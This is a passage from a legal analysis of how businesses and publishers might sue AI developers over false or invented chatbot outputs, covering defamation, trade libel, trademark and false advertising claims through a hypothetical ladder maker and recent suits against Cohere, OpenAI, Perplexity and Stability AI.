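The original complaint has five counts. Three are for defamation: ordinary defamation, statements so damaging that the law presumes harm, and defamation by implication. The fourth relies on the Minnesota Deceptive Trade Practices Act, and the fifth asks the court to declare the statements unlawful. Volokh reports that the plaintiffs also include four of the company's officers, whom some overviews had named.

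Defamation was the obvious choice for an accusation of cheating homeowners. Wolf River is apparently a private figure, so it should only need to prove negligence to show fault. In its letter to Google, the company also claimed presumed damages "without requiring proof of specific financial harm", which trade libel never allows. The officers may be able to recover for distress and harm to their own reputations.

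Under trade libel, Wolf River would have to prove that Google knew the accusation was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The original complaint alleges that Google acted knowingly and maliciously, but offers little support for this because it doesn't describe any earlier request for a correction. The damages would be harder to prove too. All the lost deals in the complaint date from March 2025, but the $24.7 million is for 2024, so Wolf River would need evidence connecting Google to the sales it lost that year.

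The fourth count is the closest to trade libel. Minnesota's act forbids a business to disparage another's goods, services or business with false or misleading statements of fact. On this count Wolf River seeks an injunction and legal costs but no damages. The act does not require proof of lost profits or an intent to deceive before a court grants an injunction, so a company that could not win a trade libel case might still get one. Google could respond that the act exempts publishers who reproduce material without knowing that it is deceptive. It would have difficulty using that defence for an overview that added an accusation its sources did not contain.

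### Which lost sales a business can trace

The hotel in *Annbar* calculated its loss in two ways, and the Missouri Court of Appeals accepted one of them. The hotel's manager first compared the period with the previous year, found 12,830 fewer room nights, and put the lost profit at about $200,000. The court called this too speculative. The manager also counted 823 room nights that, according to the American Express system's own records, callers had asked about or tried to book through the system. He put that loss at about $27,000, including food and drink, and the court accepted this as sufficient evidence. American Express counted 653 nights and a loss of $11,372, but that dispute was for a jury to resolve.

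The court relied on a *Restatement* rule that lets a plaintiff prove its loss without naming the lost customers when they are impossible to identify. The plaintiff must show with reasonable certainty that the falsehood reduced its sales, and must rule out other causes.

Suppose Brindlemark earns $35 in profit on each T6, and a chatbot repeats the false hinge claim for six months. The firm might put together the following evidence:

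| Loss | Evidence | Ladders | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A painting contractor cancels an order | The contractor's email, with a screenshot of the hinge claim | 200 | $7,000 |
| Other people read the hinge claim and do not buy | The developer's logs show 500 such users, and an expert estimates that 40 of them would have bought a T6 | 40 | $1,400 |
| T6 sales fall generally | Sales drop from 10,000 to 8,500 | 1,500 | $52,500 |

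The contractor's cancelled order is the easiest loss to trace. The developer could still argue that the contractor had other reasons to cancel, so an email giving the reason is stronger evidence than a screenshot alone.

The estimate from the logs is similar to the hotel's figure of 823 nights but weaker, because someone who asks whether a ladder is safe is less likely to make a purchase than someone trying to book a room.

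The chatbot probably did not cause most of the general fall. Suppose sales of Brindlemark's other stepladders, which the chatbot described correctly, fell by 9% in the same months. T6 sales would then probably have fallen by about 900 anyway, which leaves 600 ladders and $21,000. Those 600 already include the 240 ladders in the first two rows, so Brindlemark cannot add the three losses together. If a competitor also cut the price of a similar ladder that spring, it would be hard to attribute the remaining 360 lost sales to the chatbot.

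### False statements that insult nobody

A false statement can be trade libel even if it isn't insulting. In one of the American Law Institute's examples, a buyer goes elsewhere after being falsely told that a timber importer does not deal in mahogany. Another, a false report that a merchant has died, comes from *Ratcliffe v. Evans* (1892), an English case about a newspaper report that a firm had gone out of business. Trade libel would therefore be the natural American claim for the Viridian Bookshop, which Google's AI listed as permanently closed. But the shop would have to prove that Google knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. It would also have to separate the customers it lost because of the summary from those it lost for other reasons.

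The opposite error is a false statement that a business offers something it does not. OpenCage sells geocoding, which converts addresses to map coordinates and back. In early 2023 it noticed that new users had heard of it from ChatGPT, made a few requests and left. ChatGPT was recommending the service for locating a mobile phone from its number, and providing sample code. OpenCage had never offered this and had no technical means to do it. Disappointed users were soon writing to its support staff every day.

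Soundslice, which turns photographs of sheet music into playable files, had a similar surprise. *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (Holovaty, 2025) describes how screenshots of ChatGPT conversations turned up among the uploads. They contained guitar music written in plain text, which ChatGPT had wrongly told users the site could play. PC Gamer's *Gaslight-driven development* reports that five to ten of these images arrived each day for a month or two. The company built the missing feature instead of posting disclaimers.

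Neither firm describes losing an existing customer because of the error. ChatGPT sent them new users, some of whom might have stayed. The firms mainly lost staff time and, less measurably, the goodwill of people who blamed them for a broken promise.

Money spent dealing with a falsehood can count as special damages. The American Law Institute gives the example of an employer who lies to the tax authorities about a worker's salary and has to pay for the worker's legal defence. Another section of the *Restatement* allows recovery of reasonable expenses for counteracting the false statement, which seems to include the expense of answering customers who have read it.

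The business must still have spent extra money. Suppose a chatbot says that Brindlemark repairs other makers' ladders, and the firm gets fifteen calls a day about this for sixty working days. At ten minutes each, the calls take 150 hours. If Brindlemark hires temporary help at $30 an hour, it spends $4,500. If its usual staff answer the calls during quiet moments, it spends nothing extra, and a court might well find no special damages. Soundslice would find it even harder to recover the cost of building a new feature, because it chose to build the feature and may profit from it, and a notice on its website would have cost less.

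Wasted support costs are therefore probably enough in principle, but they would seldom justify the cost of a lawsuit. Proving fault would also be a problem. OpenCage blames the error on YouTube tutorials that had already misdescribed its service. If OpenCage is right, the AI developer could say that the false information came from somebody else and that it had no reason to doubt the claim before anyone complained.

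### Malicious falsehood in England

English courts call this claim malicious falsehood. The UK Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *George v Cannell and another* traces the modern definition to *Ratcliffe v. Evans* and explains that the "actual damage" it requires means financial loss. Parliament relaxed that requirement in 1952, so a claimant no longer has to prove special damage if the false statement was in writing and likely to cause financial loss. In *George v Cannell*, a majority held that such a claimant can win even if no loss followed, but will then receive only nominal damages.

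Brindlemark could therefore win a judgment in England over the hinge claim without finding the contractor who cancelled. It would still have to prove malice, which usually means the defendant knew the statement was false, did not care whether it was true, or had an improper motive. A developer that was merely careless would not be liable, as in most of the United States.

English defamation law is stricter about a company's losses. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a business that trades for profit must show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. Wolf River could not rely on presumed harm in England, and its cancelled contracts would be essential evidence. The 2013 test does not apply to malicious falsehood, so an English company with small losses may find it easier to prove harm under that claim, if it can also prove malice.

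## Invented material published under a company's name

Defamation and trade libel depend on the content of statements about a company. Some AI outputs contain nothing negative about a company but put its name on material it never made. If a chatbot invents a sensible safety guide and attributes it to Brindlemark, the company may not lose reputation or sales. It still has reason to object, because people mistake the text for Brindlemark's.

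Trademark law deals with complaints about AI-invented material published under a company's name. News and reference publishers have brought most of these trademark claims, probably because readers choose their work largely by the name on it.

### Three claims under the Lanham Act

A trademark is a word, logo or other sign that tells buyers who is behind a product. The Lanham Act, the main federal trademark statute, offers three claims that publishers have used against invented attributions:

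| Claim | Names it covers | What the plaintiff has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Trademark infringement, 15 U.S.C. 1114 | Registered trademarks | Commercial use that is likely to confuse people |
| False designation of origin, 15 U.S.C. 1125(a)(1)(A) | Registered and unregistered marks | Commercial use that is likely to confuse people about who made or approved something |
| Dilution, 15 U.S.C. 1125(c) | Famous marks only | Commercial use that is likely to make the mark less distinctive (blurring) or harm its reputation (tarnishment), even if nobody is confused |

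"Brindlemark" is a made-up word that describes nothing about ladders, so courts would probably protect it even if the firm had never registered it.

None of these claims requires proof that the developer knew the material was invented or was careless, which is a large advantage over trade libel. The developer's state of mind can still affect the remedy. In a dilution case, for example, the plaintiff can recover money only if the defendant acted wilfully. An injunction is easier to get, because courts presume irreparable harm once the plaintiff proves a violation. Section 230 probably doesn't bar these claims, because it has an exception for intellectual property.

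### When readers are likely to be confused

For infringement and false designation of origin, the central question is whether an appreciable number of ordinary buyers are likely to be misled. The federal courts in New York, which are hearing the main AI cases, usually consider eight factors from *Polaroid v. Polarad* (1961):

- how strong the plaintiff's mark is
- how similar the two marks are
- how closely the products compete
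- whether the plaintiff is likely to enter the defendant's market
- whether anyone has actually been confused
- whether the defendant chose its mark in good faith
- how good the defendant's product is
- how sophisticated the buyers are

Judges developed this list for companies with similar brand names, and it fits false attribution awkwardly. A reader who knows that a chatbot's developer is not *The Guardian* may still believe that the newspaper wrote an article the chatbot made up.

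A defendant may also use a trademark to refer to its owner, which lawyers call nominative fair use. A garage can advertise that it repairs Volkswagens, and in *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, let eBay use Tiffany's name to describe genuine Tiffany jewellery. That court adds three questions to the usual eight factors: whether the defendant needed the mark to identify the product, whether it used more of the mark than necessary, and whether it suggested that the owner sponsored or endorsed it. The rule helps protect chatbots that correctly cite a newspaper from trademark claims.

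### *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*

The fullest ruling on invented articles came in a suit that fourteen publishers, including *The Guardian*, Forbes and Condé Nast, brought against the Canadian AI company Cohere in February 2025. Cohere sells access to language models called Command, and users could switch retrieval on or off. The publishers say that with retrieval on, Command infringed their copyright by copying their articles or summarizing them too closely. With retrieval off, it often made up the article a user had asked for.

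In one example, Command was asked for a *Guardian* article of October 7, 2024, about survivors of the massacre at the Nova music festival in Israel returning to the site. It produced text labeled as an excerpt from the article, with a 2022 publication date and a reporter's name, but the text described a 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia. According to the publishers, it presented a man who had died in the shooting as a survivor who had returned to the scene, and quoted him. *The Guardian* never published that text.

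Cohere asked the court to dismiss the trademark claims, but Judge Colleen McMahon refused on November 13, 2025 (*Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*).

Cohere first argued that it had not used the marks "in commerce", because its customers buy access to a model, not particular answers, and each answer goes to one user. McMahon replied that the publishers' names appeared in a free trial meant to attract paying customers. She also accepted that people who trusted a fake article might not visit the real publisher, which would then lose subscriptions and advertising. It did not matter at this stage that the publishers' own investigators had obtained the examples.

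Cohere objected that the publishers had not named anyone who was actually confused. McMahon held that they did not have to. She added that courts can skip the *Polaroid* factors when the defendant uses an identical mark, as Command did. In case the factors did apply, she pointed to the strength of the publishers' names, their competition with Command as sources of news, and the lack of any sign that an article was fake. Several publishers had also announced licensing deals with other AI companies, so a user might assume that Cohere had one.

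The shortcut for identical marks is the least convincing part of this reasoning. It makes sense for a counterfeit handbag, where the label may be the buyer's only clue to who made it. But a Command user sees the newspaper's name inside Cohere's chat window, so a court should consider the whole screen. McMahon's other reasons are better. A user who asks for a *Guardian* article and gets one with a headline, a date and a reporter's name has little reason to suspect that the newspaper had nothing to do with it.

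Cohere's last main argument was nominative fair use. It said that it had used the publishers' names only to identify the articles that users requested, and that mistakes in the text did not change this. The publishers answered that, by this logic, anyone could put Chanel's name on a handbag that Chanel had not made. They said that if a user requested an article from the *Fort Worth Star-Telegram* and Cohere replied that it did not have the article, it would be using the newspaper's name only to refer to the newspaper. But if Cohere replied "Here is the article from the Fort Worth Star-Telegram" and then supplied invented text, it would be presenting its own work as the newspaper's.

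McMahon agreed with the publishers' reasoning but did not finally reject the defence. She calls herself "doubtful" that nominative fair use applies and declines to decide the question before there is evidence. The law firm Thompson Coburn writes that she found that it does not apply, which matches the heading above this passage in her decision but not the passage itself.

The case is still at the evidence-gathering stage. In June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the publishers to give Cohere their policies on using AI in their newsrooms (Weld, 2026, *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*). There has been no report of a trial or a final ruling on the invented articles.

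### The objection from *Dastar*

The main legal obstacle to these claims is *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). Fox had let the copyright expire on a 1949 television series about the Second World War. Dastar copied and edited the series, then sold it on video as its own work. Fox sued for false designation of origin, arguing that Dastar had hidden where the material came from.

The Supreme Court ruled for Dastar, holding that the "origin" of goods means whoever produced the physical goods for sale, not the author of the ideas or words they contain. Dastar had produced the videotapes, so its label was accurate. The Court worried that requiring credit for authors under the Lanham Act would give them a kind of copyright that never expired.

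Judges have applied this rule well beyond videotapes. According to the law professor Rebecca Tushnet, a New York federal court held in *McKenzie v. Artists Rights Society* (2024) that *Dastar* barred a claim over allegedly false assertions of rights in public-domain works.

Developers can make a similar argument. Cohere produces Command's output and displays it on its own website. A false statement that *The Guardian* wrote the text concerns authorship, which is the kind of origin that *Dastar* excludes.

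McMahon answered that *Dastar* involved reverse passing off, in which a company sells someone else's work as its own. The publishers accuse Cohere of ordinary passing off, which means presenting its own work as someone else's. She found nothing in *Dastar* that bars such a claim.

This describes the case correctly, but the direction of the false credit cannot settle the matter by itself. If "origin" never includes the author of a text, it should not matter whether the defendant gives the author too little credit or too much.

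There are stronger reasons to let the publishers' claim proceed. *Dastar* left room for "origin" to include a trademark owner who stands behind goods that another company physically makes. A newspaper stands behind its articles in a similar way, since readers take its name to mean that its editors accept responsibility for them. The Court's worry about endless copyright also does not apply, because *The Guardian* has no copyright, expired or otherwise, in an article it never wrote, and it is not asking to control anyone's use of its work.

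In *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023), a case about a dog toy that resembled a whiskey bottle, the Supreme Court held that a product's expressive content does not exempt it from ordinary trademark rules when the defendant uses the mark to identify the product's source. An invented article published under a newspaper's name seems to use the name in this way.

This reply works when the name serves as a label on the text, but much less well when a chatbot writes an answer in its own voice and wrongly adds that "*The Guardian* reported" something. The reader then knows that the chatbot produced the answer and is wrong only about what the newspaper reported. If that were enough for a trademark claim, a newspaper that misquoted a rival could infringe the rival's trademark.

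### Dilution and the need for fame

A dilution claim avoids much of this argument because it doesn't require confusion about origin. But only the owner of a mark widely recognized by the general public across the United States can bring one. Brindlemark can't meet that requirement, and even a firm that every builder in the country knew would probably fail, because fame within one trade is not enough.

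The New York Times's December 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft included a trademark dilution claim. According to the trademark law blog The TMCA, the complaint described wholly fabricated articles attributed to the newspaper, some with links that led nowhere. The *Daily News* and several other newspapers brought similar claims. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that the court allowed important parts of these cases to continue in April 2025. The surviving claims included the *Daily News* plaintiffs' dilution claims against both companies.

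The same judge, Sidney Stein (2025), explained the fame requirement further that December in *Opinion & Order*, in a case the publisher Ziff Davis brought against OpenAI. Ziff Davis alleged that ChatGPT had misleadingly or inaccurately attributed content to its publications, and said seven of its marks were famous. Stein let the claim continue for only one of them, Mashable.

The complaint said that Mashable had an average of 12.9 million visitors a month and 22.7 million social media followers, and that it operated "under the MASHABLE Mark". For the other six, which included CNET, PCMag and IGN, the complaint described well-known publications but did not say that they operated under the marks. It also gave no revenue figures for individual publications and no details of how Ziff Davis had advertised the marks. At least one of the six had 23.9 million visitors a month, far more than Mashable.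 The result therefore depended partly on how Ziff Davis's lawyers drafted the complaint, and is poor evidence that the public knows Mashable better than CNET.

OpenAI's objections to the dilution claim concerned fame, so Stein did not have to decide whether an invented attribution is likely to damage a famous mark. It is easy to see how a fabricated article could make a newspaper look careless or dishonest, but it will be harder to show that enough people saw such articles to affect what the public thinks of *The New York Times*.

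### The claims against Perplexity and OpenAI

Several later suits concern systems that search the web, whose fabrications tend to be smaller and mixed with real reporting. Most are against Perplexity, whose "answer engine" retrieves pages and writes an answer with links to them. No court has yet issued a reported decision on whether any of these answers infringes or dilutes a trademark.

In October 2024, Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, and the owner of the *New York Post* filed the earliest of the Perplexity suits discussed here. They allege that Perplexity made up text and attributed it to their publications, according to Loeb & Loeb (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the court refused to dismiss the suit or move it to California, a ruling that concerned only where the case should be heard.

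Encyclopaedia Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster sued Perplexity in September 2025. They also object to false attributions. Britannica (2025) reports over one billion visits to its website in 2024, a figure that may help to show fame. In November, Perplexity asked the court to dismiss one claim, about its answers to users' questions (Weld, 2025, *Perplexity Asks Judge To Toss User AI Output Claim*).

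The two reference publishers then sued OpenAI on March 13, 2026. They say OpenAI had rebuffed their approach about a licence in November 2024 (Fortune, 2026). They object that ChatGPT attributes invented content to them, and that it shows real content next to their names without telling the reader that it has left parts out. Piracy Monitor's *Encyclopedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster say OpenAI uses their content as clickbait* quotes their allegation that users will think the publishers approved both. AI Law Wiki's *Encyclopaedia Britannica v OpenAI Inc* recorded no rulings as of April 2026.

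The law firm Reed Smith notes that a trademark claim over how an AI product labels an answer does not depend on proof that the developer copied protected writing. A developer could therefore face such a claim even if it had licensed every page it trained on or persuaded a court that its training was fair use.

The New York Times brought its own suit against Perplexity in December 2025. In its motion to dismiss, Perplexity (2026) argued that *Cohere* was different because the Times had not accused Perplexity of using newspapers' names in advertising. This is a fair answer to McMahon's point about the free trial, but not to her other point, that fake articles may draw readers away from the publisher.

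Perplexity had a better argument about the complaint's two examples of alleged hallucinations, neither of which bore the name of *The New York Times*. Both involved other publications in the Times group. In one, Perplexity allegedly claimed that the product-review site Wirecutter had praised a product when it had not. In the other, it allegedly attributed invented content to the sports site The Athletic. Where the newspaper's name did appear, it was usually a small link to the newspaper's own article, which looks like ordinary nominative use. Perplexity also argued that Wirecutter and The Athletic were known mainly to shoppers and sports fans and were not famous enough for a dilution claim.

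The Times and the *Chicago Tribune*, which has a parallel case, responded in May 2026 that Perplexity could not blame users for the outputs of a system it had built, according to Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025).

That same month, CNN (2026) also sued Perplexity, partly over false claims of affiliation. An answer had named CNN as a partner in Perplexity's paid news service, Comet Plus. Perplexity's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff’s Complaint* (2026) replies that the answer was accurate because CNN had agreed to join before the deal ended. That may excuse describing CNN as a launch partner, but not telling users that they could still get CNN's premium content if they could not.

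CNN's main example of invented content was a set of nonsensical quotations that Perplexity attributed to CNN after a user asked for remarks by Mikel Arteta, the manager of the football club Arsenal. Perplexity calls this a technical malfunction and says no reasonable user would think CNN had reported such gibberish. It also says its system gave a warning that the quotations seemed garbled and that the user should not blame CNN.

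This warning was about particular words, unlike a standing disclaimer, so it makes confusion and damage to CNN's reputation less likely. But it helps Perplexity only with inventions that the system catches. A believable invented quotation would carry no such warning, and readers would be much more likely to accept it.

### Generated watermarks in England

An English court has gone further than the American ones and decided, after a trial, that Stability AI infringed trademarks of the photo agency Getty Images. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion models generate pictures from written descriptions. Getty stamps its preview photographs with watermarks that show its name or that of its iStock service. Some versions of Stable Diffusion put these watermarks, often distorted, on new pictures that Getty had nothing to do with.

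In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found that some watermarks generated by early versions of Stability's models were infringing. She called her findings historic and extremely limited in scope. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2025), who compares the case with *Cohere*, says the important point is that Stability could be liable for watermarks that appeared in response to users' prompts. The judge did not accept that the users alone were responsible, since Stability had controlled the training.

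A trademark claim is easier to make over a watermark than over a newspaper's name in a chatbot's answer, because a watermark exists to show where a picture comes from. A viewer may well think that Getty supplied or licensed the picture, and would not take the watermark for a passing reference. But Getty had to bring evidence for particular marks and versions of the models, and much of its claim failed. The judge also rejected Getty's argument that the watermarks had harmed its trademarks' reputation, a claim roughly equivalent to dilution in the United States. If American judges require similar evidence when deciding cases after trial, publishers will need more than a few striking examples from their own investigators.

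### Three outputs under Brindlemark's name

Suppose Brindlemark has an article on its website about choosing a stepladder. A chatbot might misuse the firm's name by inventing a whole safety guide, reproducing the real article with one false sentence added, or summarizing the article correctly but inventing a quotation.

**An invented guide.** A user asks for Brindlemark's safety advice, and the chatbot answers "Here is Brindlemark's 2023 safety guide", followed by two pages of invented text. This is very close to the fake *Guardian* article. Brindlemark would have a good claim for false designation of origin, because the guide carries its name and the user can't tell that the firm had no part in it.

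Brindlemark would still have a harder time than a newspaper. It sells ladders, so it cannot say that the fake guide replaces a product it would have sold, and it does not compete with the chatbot. It would have to rely more on arguing that the developer uses such answers to attract customers. The developer might also argue that a free safety guide is not one of Brindlemark's goods. Brindlemark could reply that people who buy a ladder expect the manufacturer to take responsibility for its safety instructions.

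If the chatbot reproduces a real Brindlemark article but adds one false sentence, saying that the T6 "may be placed on a sturdy table", the developer has a better argument for nominative fair use because the attribution to Brindlemark is mostly accurate.

The Second Circuit's decision in *Gilliam v. ABC* (1976) helps Brindlemark. The television network ABC had cut about a quarter of the material from programmes by the comedy group Monty Python, and the court held that presenting a badly distorted version as the group's work could violate the Lanham Act. Britannica's complaint about undisclosed omissions is similar. But *Gilliam* came long before *Dastar*, and it is uncertain how much of it survives.

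The Athletic's example falls into this category too. Perplexity observes in a footnote that the answer seems to have come from a real article, with outcomes added. A court would probably consider how much the addition changed the article. A wrong publication date would hardly turn Brindlemark's article into someone else's product, but advice to stand a ladder on a table might. If the chatbot had copied most of the article, Brindlemark could also sue for copyright infringement without having to prove that the added sentence was false.

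**A correct summary with a false quotation.** The chatbot explains the article accurately and links to it, but invents a quotation from Brindlemark's owner, "most people buy a ladder that is too short". Although readers will be wrong about the owner's words, they will know that the chatbot wrote the summary. The firm's name identifies whose article is being summarized, which nominative fair use permits. The trademark claim would probably fail unless the chatbot presented the whole answer as Brindlemark's own.

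Defamation law might help if the quotation were damaging. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a made-up quotation can be false under defamation law if it materially changes the meaning of what the speaker said. An invented remark about short ladders would harm nobody, so Brindlemark would probably have no claim. If the chatbot had invented a remark praising Vostrel's roof hooks, Brindlemark could consider a false endorsement claim.

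## False endorsement and false advertising

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that Brindlemark is an official partner of Vostrel and recommends Vostrel's roof hooks. The user may buy the hooks because Brindlemark seems to approve of them, though the user won't believe that Brindlemark makes them. This is false endorsement, which misleads people about a firm's approval, sponsorship or affiliation. False advertising misdescribes what somebody sells, for example by claiming in a sales pitch that the T6's hinges crack. Both claims come from the same section of the Lanham Act, and lawyers often plead them together, but a plaintiff must prove different things for each.

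| | False endorsement, 15 U.S.C. 1125(a)(1)(A) | False advertising, 15 U.S.C. 1125(a)(1)(B) |
|---|---|---|
| What is false | A firm's approval, sponsorship or affiliation | The nature, qualities or geographic origin of anyone's goods, services or commercial activities |
| Where it must appear | In connection with goods or services | In "commercial advertising or promotion" |
| Protectable name or mark | Required | Not required |
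| Proof that people are misled | Likely confusion | Presumed if the statement is literally false; otherwise the plaintiff needs evidence |
| Importance to buyers | Not a separate element | Required |

Judges generally don't let a plaintiff avoid the rules for false endorsement by calling the claim false advertising, or the reverse. Tushnet reports on a December 2025 ruling by a New York court in a dispute over a designer's name on cookware. The plaintiff said buyers would wrongly think the seller had permission to use the name, and the court dismissed the false advertising claim because it repeated the trademark claim.

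The choice also affects whether a developer can invoke Section 230. The Ninth Circuit held in *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019) that the statute's intellectual property exception does not cover a false advertising claim unless the claim involves intellectual property. A developer sued for false advertising over the hinge statement could therefore invoke Section 230, but it would have to show that the statement came from someone else.

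### Cloned voices in *Lehrman v. Lovo*

Two New York voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, tested both claims in a suit against Lovo, which sells AI-generated voice-overs. According to their complaint, anonymous buyers who worked for Lovo paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400 for recordings through the freelance site Fiverr. The buyers promised Lehrman that his recordings were for internal research only, and told Sage that nobody outside would hear hers. Lovo then cloned both voices and offered them to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". The actors found out when they heard what sounded like Lehrman narrating a podcast.

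In July 2025, Judge J. Paul Oetken dismissed both of the voice actors' Lanham Act claims in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* Courts have long let celebrities sue over advertisements that use their faces without permission, and Oetken saw no reason to exclude voices. He also held that a plaintiff need not be a celebrity if enough consumers would recognize the person and infer an endorsement. The actors lost because a voice actor's voice is itself the product being sold. Oetken compared their case with one over a calendar containing photographs of Babe Ruth, in which buyers would have seen the pictures as part of the calendar's content rather than as a sign of who made or endorsed it.

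The false advertising claim failed for other reasons. Lovo had openly marketed the voices as clones. Its promise that customers would receive all commercial rights may have been untrue, but it concerned licensing, not the qualities of the voices. Oetken let the actors continue with claims for breach of contract and claims under New York's laws on consumer protection and the unauthorized use of a person's voice. Tushnet (2025) calls the opinion a useful map in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, though she might not agree with every detail.

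Companies are in a stronger position than the actors were on the point that decided the false endorsement claim. Brindlemark puts its name on ladders to tell buyers whose ladders they are, and trademark law protects that use of a name. But New York's statute on names and voices protects living people, so a company that loses its federal claim can't use it instead. A little-known company may also have a weaker claim, because Brindlemark's supposed recommendation of a roof hook may mean nothing to a buyer who has never heard of Brindlemark.

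### Who can sue, and why intent does not matter

The leading case on who may sue for false advertising is *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014). Lexmark sold printers and toner cartridges, and wanted customers to return the empty cartridges. Static Control sold microchips to businesses that refurbished those cartridges, so the two companies were not direct competitors. Static Control alleged that Lexmark falsely told these businesses that using Static Control's chips was illegal.

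Justice Scalia wrote for a unanimous Court in *Lexmark Int'l, Inc. v. Static Control* that the plaintiff and defendant in a false advertising suit do not have to be direct competitors. The plaintiff must show that the misrepresentation injured its commercial interest in its reputation or sales. Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Sets New Test in Lexmark* (2014) explains that the harm must result directly from the deception. It usually does when deceived customers stop buying from the plaintiff.

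Brindlemark can therefore sue an AI company that has never sold a ladder. A shopper who bought the wrong ladder because of the same statement cannot sue, because a consumer's loss is not this kind of commercial interest. Even a direct competitor has to show real harm. In *MillerKing v. DoNotPay* (2023), a law firm sued an online service that advertised itself as a "robot lawyer". As Tushnet describes, the case ended because the firm lacked standing. It had not identified any client or income it had lost.

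False advertising, like false endorsement and the other trademark claims, does not require the plaintiff to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or meant to deceive. This is a great advantage over trade libel when no employee has seen the statement. If the hinge claim is advertising, Brindlemark only has to prove that the claim is false, that it matters to buyers and that the firm lost sales or goodwill because of it.

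Oetken read the statute narrowly because he saw a danger in liability without intent. If a voice were automatically a trademark, he reasoned, a newcomer who happened to sound like Lehrman could be liable for infringement. Judges may read the word "advertising" narrowly too if plaintiffs ask them to apply it to every chatbot answer about a product.

### When an answer counts as advertising

The Supreme Court defines commercial speech, at its core, as speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction. *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983) concerned a harder example, a condom maker's pamphlets about sexual health. The Court considered whether the pamphlets were advertisements in form, whether they referred to a specific product and whether the company had an economic motive for sending them. It found that these factors together made the pamphlets commercial speech, though none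 was enough alone.

Courts applying the Lanham Act add further requirements. In *Best Glide v. Tag-Z* (2025), a dispute about military-style can openers, a Texas court asked whether the material was commercial speech, was meant to win business, and reached enough of the relevant buyers. Tushnet notes that the court applied this test even to Amazon's product identification numbers, on the theory that each number stood for a product page.

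Plaintiffs could have trouble meeting the requirement about reaching buyers, because a chatbot answers one person at a time. In *Fashion Boutique v. Fendi* (2002), the Second Circuit held that 27 disparaging remarks a shop's staff had allegedly made about a competitor's goods were too few to count as advertising in a market with thousands of customers. If a company's chatbot repeats the hinge claim to 5,000 shoppers, that is much closer to an advertising campaign, but Brindlemark would again need the company's logs to prove the number.

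An ordinary chatbot answer is unlikely to meet these tests. The developer earns money from its chatbot, but a magazine also earns money from its reviews. The Supreme Court protected the loudspeaker review in *Bose*, although it was written for people who might buy the product. Congress can impose liability without fault for false commercial speech because the Constitution does not protect it. If every sentence about a product were advertising, liability without fault would replace the trade libel rule, which requires plaintiffs to prove much more, and product reviewers would be liable even for innocent mistakes.

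### Expressive uses of a company's name

Developers can try a related defence against false endorsement claims, the *Rogers* test, which comes from the dancer Ginger Rogers's suit over the title of Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred*. Under the test, a court dismisses a trademark claim against an expressive work if the name has some artistic relevance to the work and doesn't explicitly mislead people about the work's source or content.

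The main limit on this defence comes from *Jack Daniel's Properties, Inc. v. VIP Products LLC* (2023), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that *Rogers* does not apply when a company uses someone else's mark to show the source of its own goods. The Court took no position on whether *Rogers* is right for other uses. Ramsey writes in *Resolving Conflicts Between Trademark and Free Speech Rights* that many trademark lawyers and professors had hoped for more guidance.

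A developer can reasonably argue that *Jack Daniel's* leaves it free to invoke *Rogers*, because a chatbot that writes about Brindlemark uses the name to refer to the company. It is harder to predict whether the developer would then win. The statement "Brindlemark recommends Vostrel roof hooks" is explicitly misleading, but it misleads people about the hooks, and the *Rogers* test concerns the source or content of the work. Judges might also doubt that a shopping answer is an artistic work. The argument for invoking *Rogers* would be much weaker if an AI company put Brindlemark's name on its own ladder-buying tool.

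### Advertising and shopping in chatbots in 2026

ChatGPT began showing advertisements on February 9, 2026, to logged-in American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The company labels the advertisements, separates them visually from the answer and says that they do not influence what ChatGPT writes. It chooses them by topic, so someone asking about recipes may see an offer for meal kits. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that interprets several turns of the conversation for this purpose.

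ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and that the service would reach 89 countries. Google also carries ads in its AI answers. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) covers a count of ads in AI Overviews, ChatGPT and AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

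OpenAI also tried selling goods directly. Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025) describes Instant Checkout, which let users buy a suggested product without leaving the chat. Merchants paid OpenAI a fee, which the company said had no effect on its product results. OpenAI later decided the feature was not flexible enough and let merchants use their own checkouts, according to its *Powering product discovery in ChatGPT*. Other companies kept selling inside the chat. In March, Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reported that Gap was making its clothes available to buy in Google's Gemini.

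The developer often writes part of the product description in these services. TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery* reports that ChatGPT may simplify a product's title and description, add labels such as "Budget-friendly" based on the model's judgement, and show out-of-date prices. OpenAI says these product results are not advertisements, but a court would also consider how the service works and who pays for it.

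### A free chatbot's answer

A homeowner asks a free chatbot about stepladders and reads the false claim that the hinges on Brindlemark's T6 crack under loads above 150 pounds. Probably nobody is liable under the Lanham Act, because the developer sells no ladders, has taken no money from a ladder maker and is not proposing a sale. Brindlemark's remaining claim is trade libel, which has a demanding fault rule.

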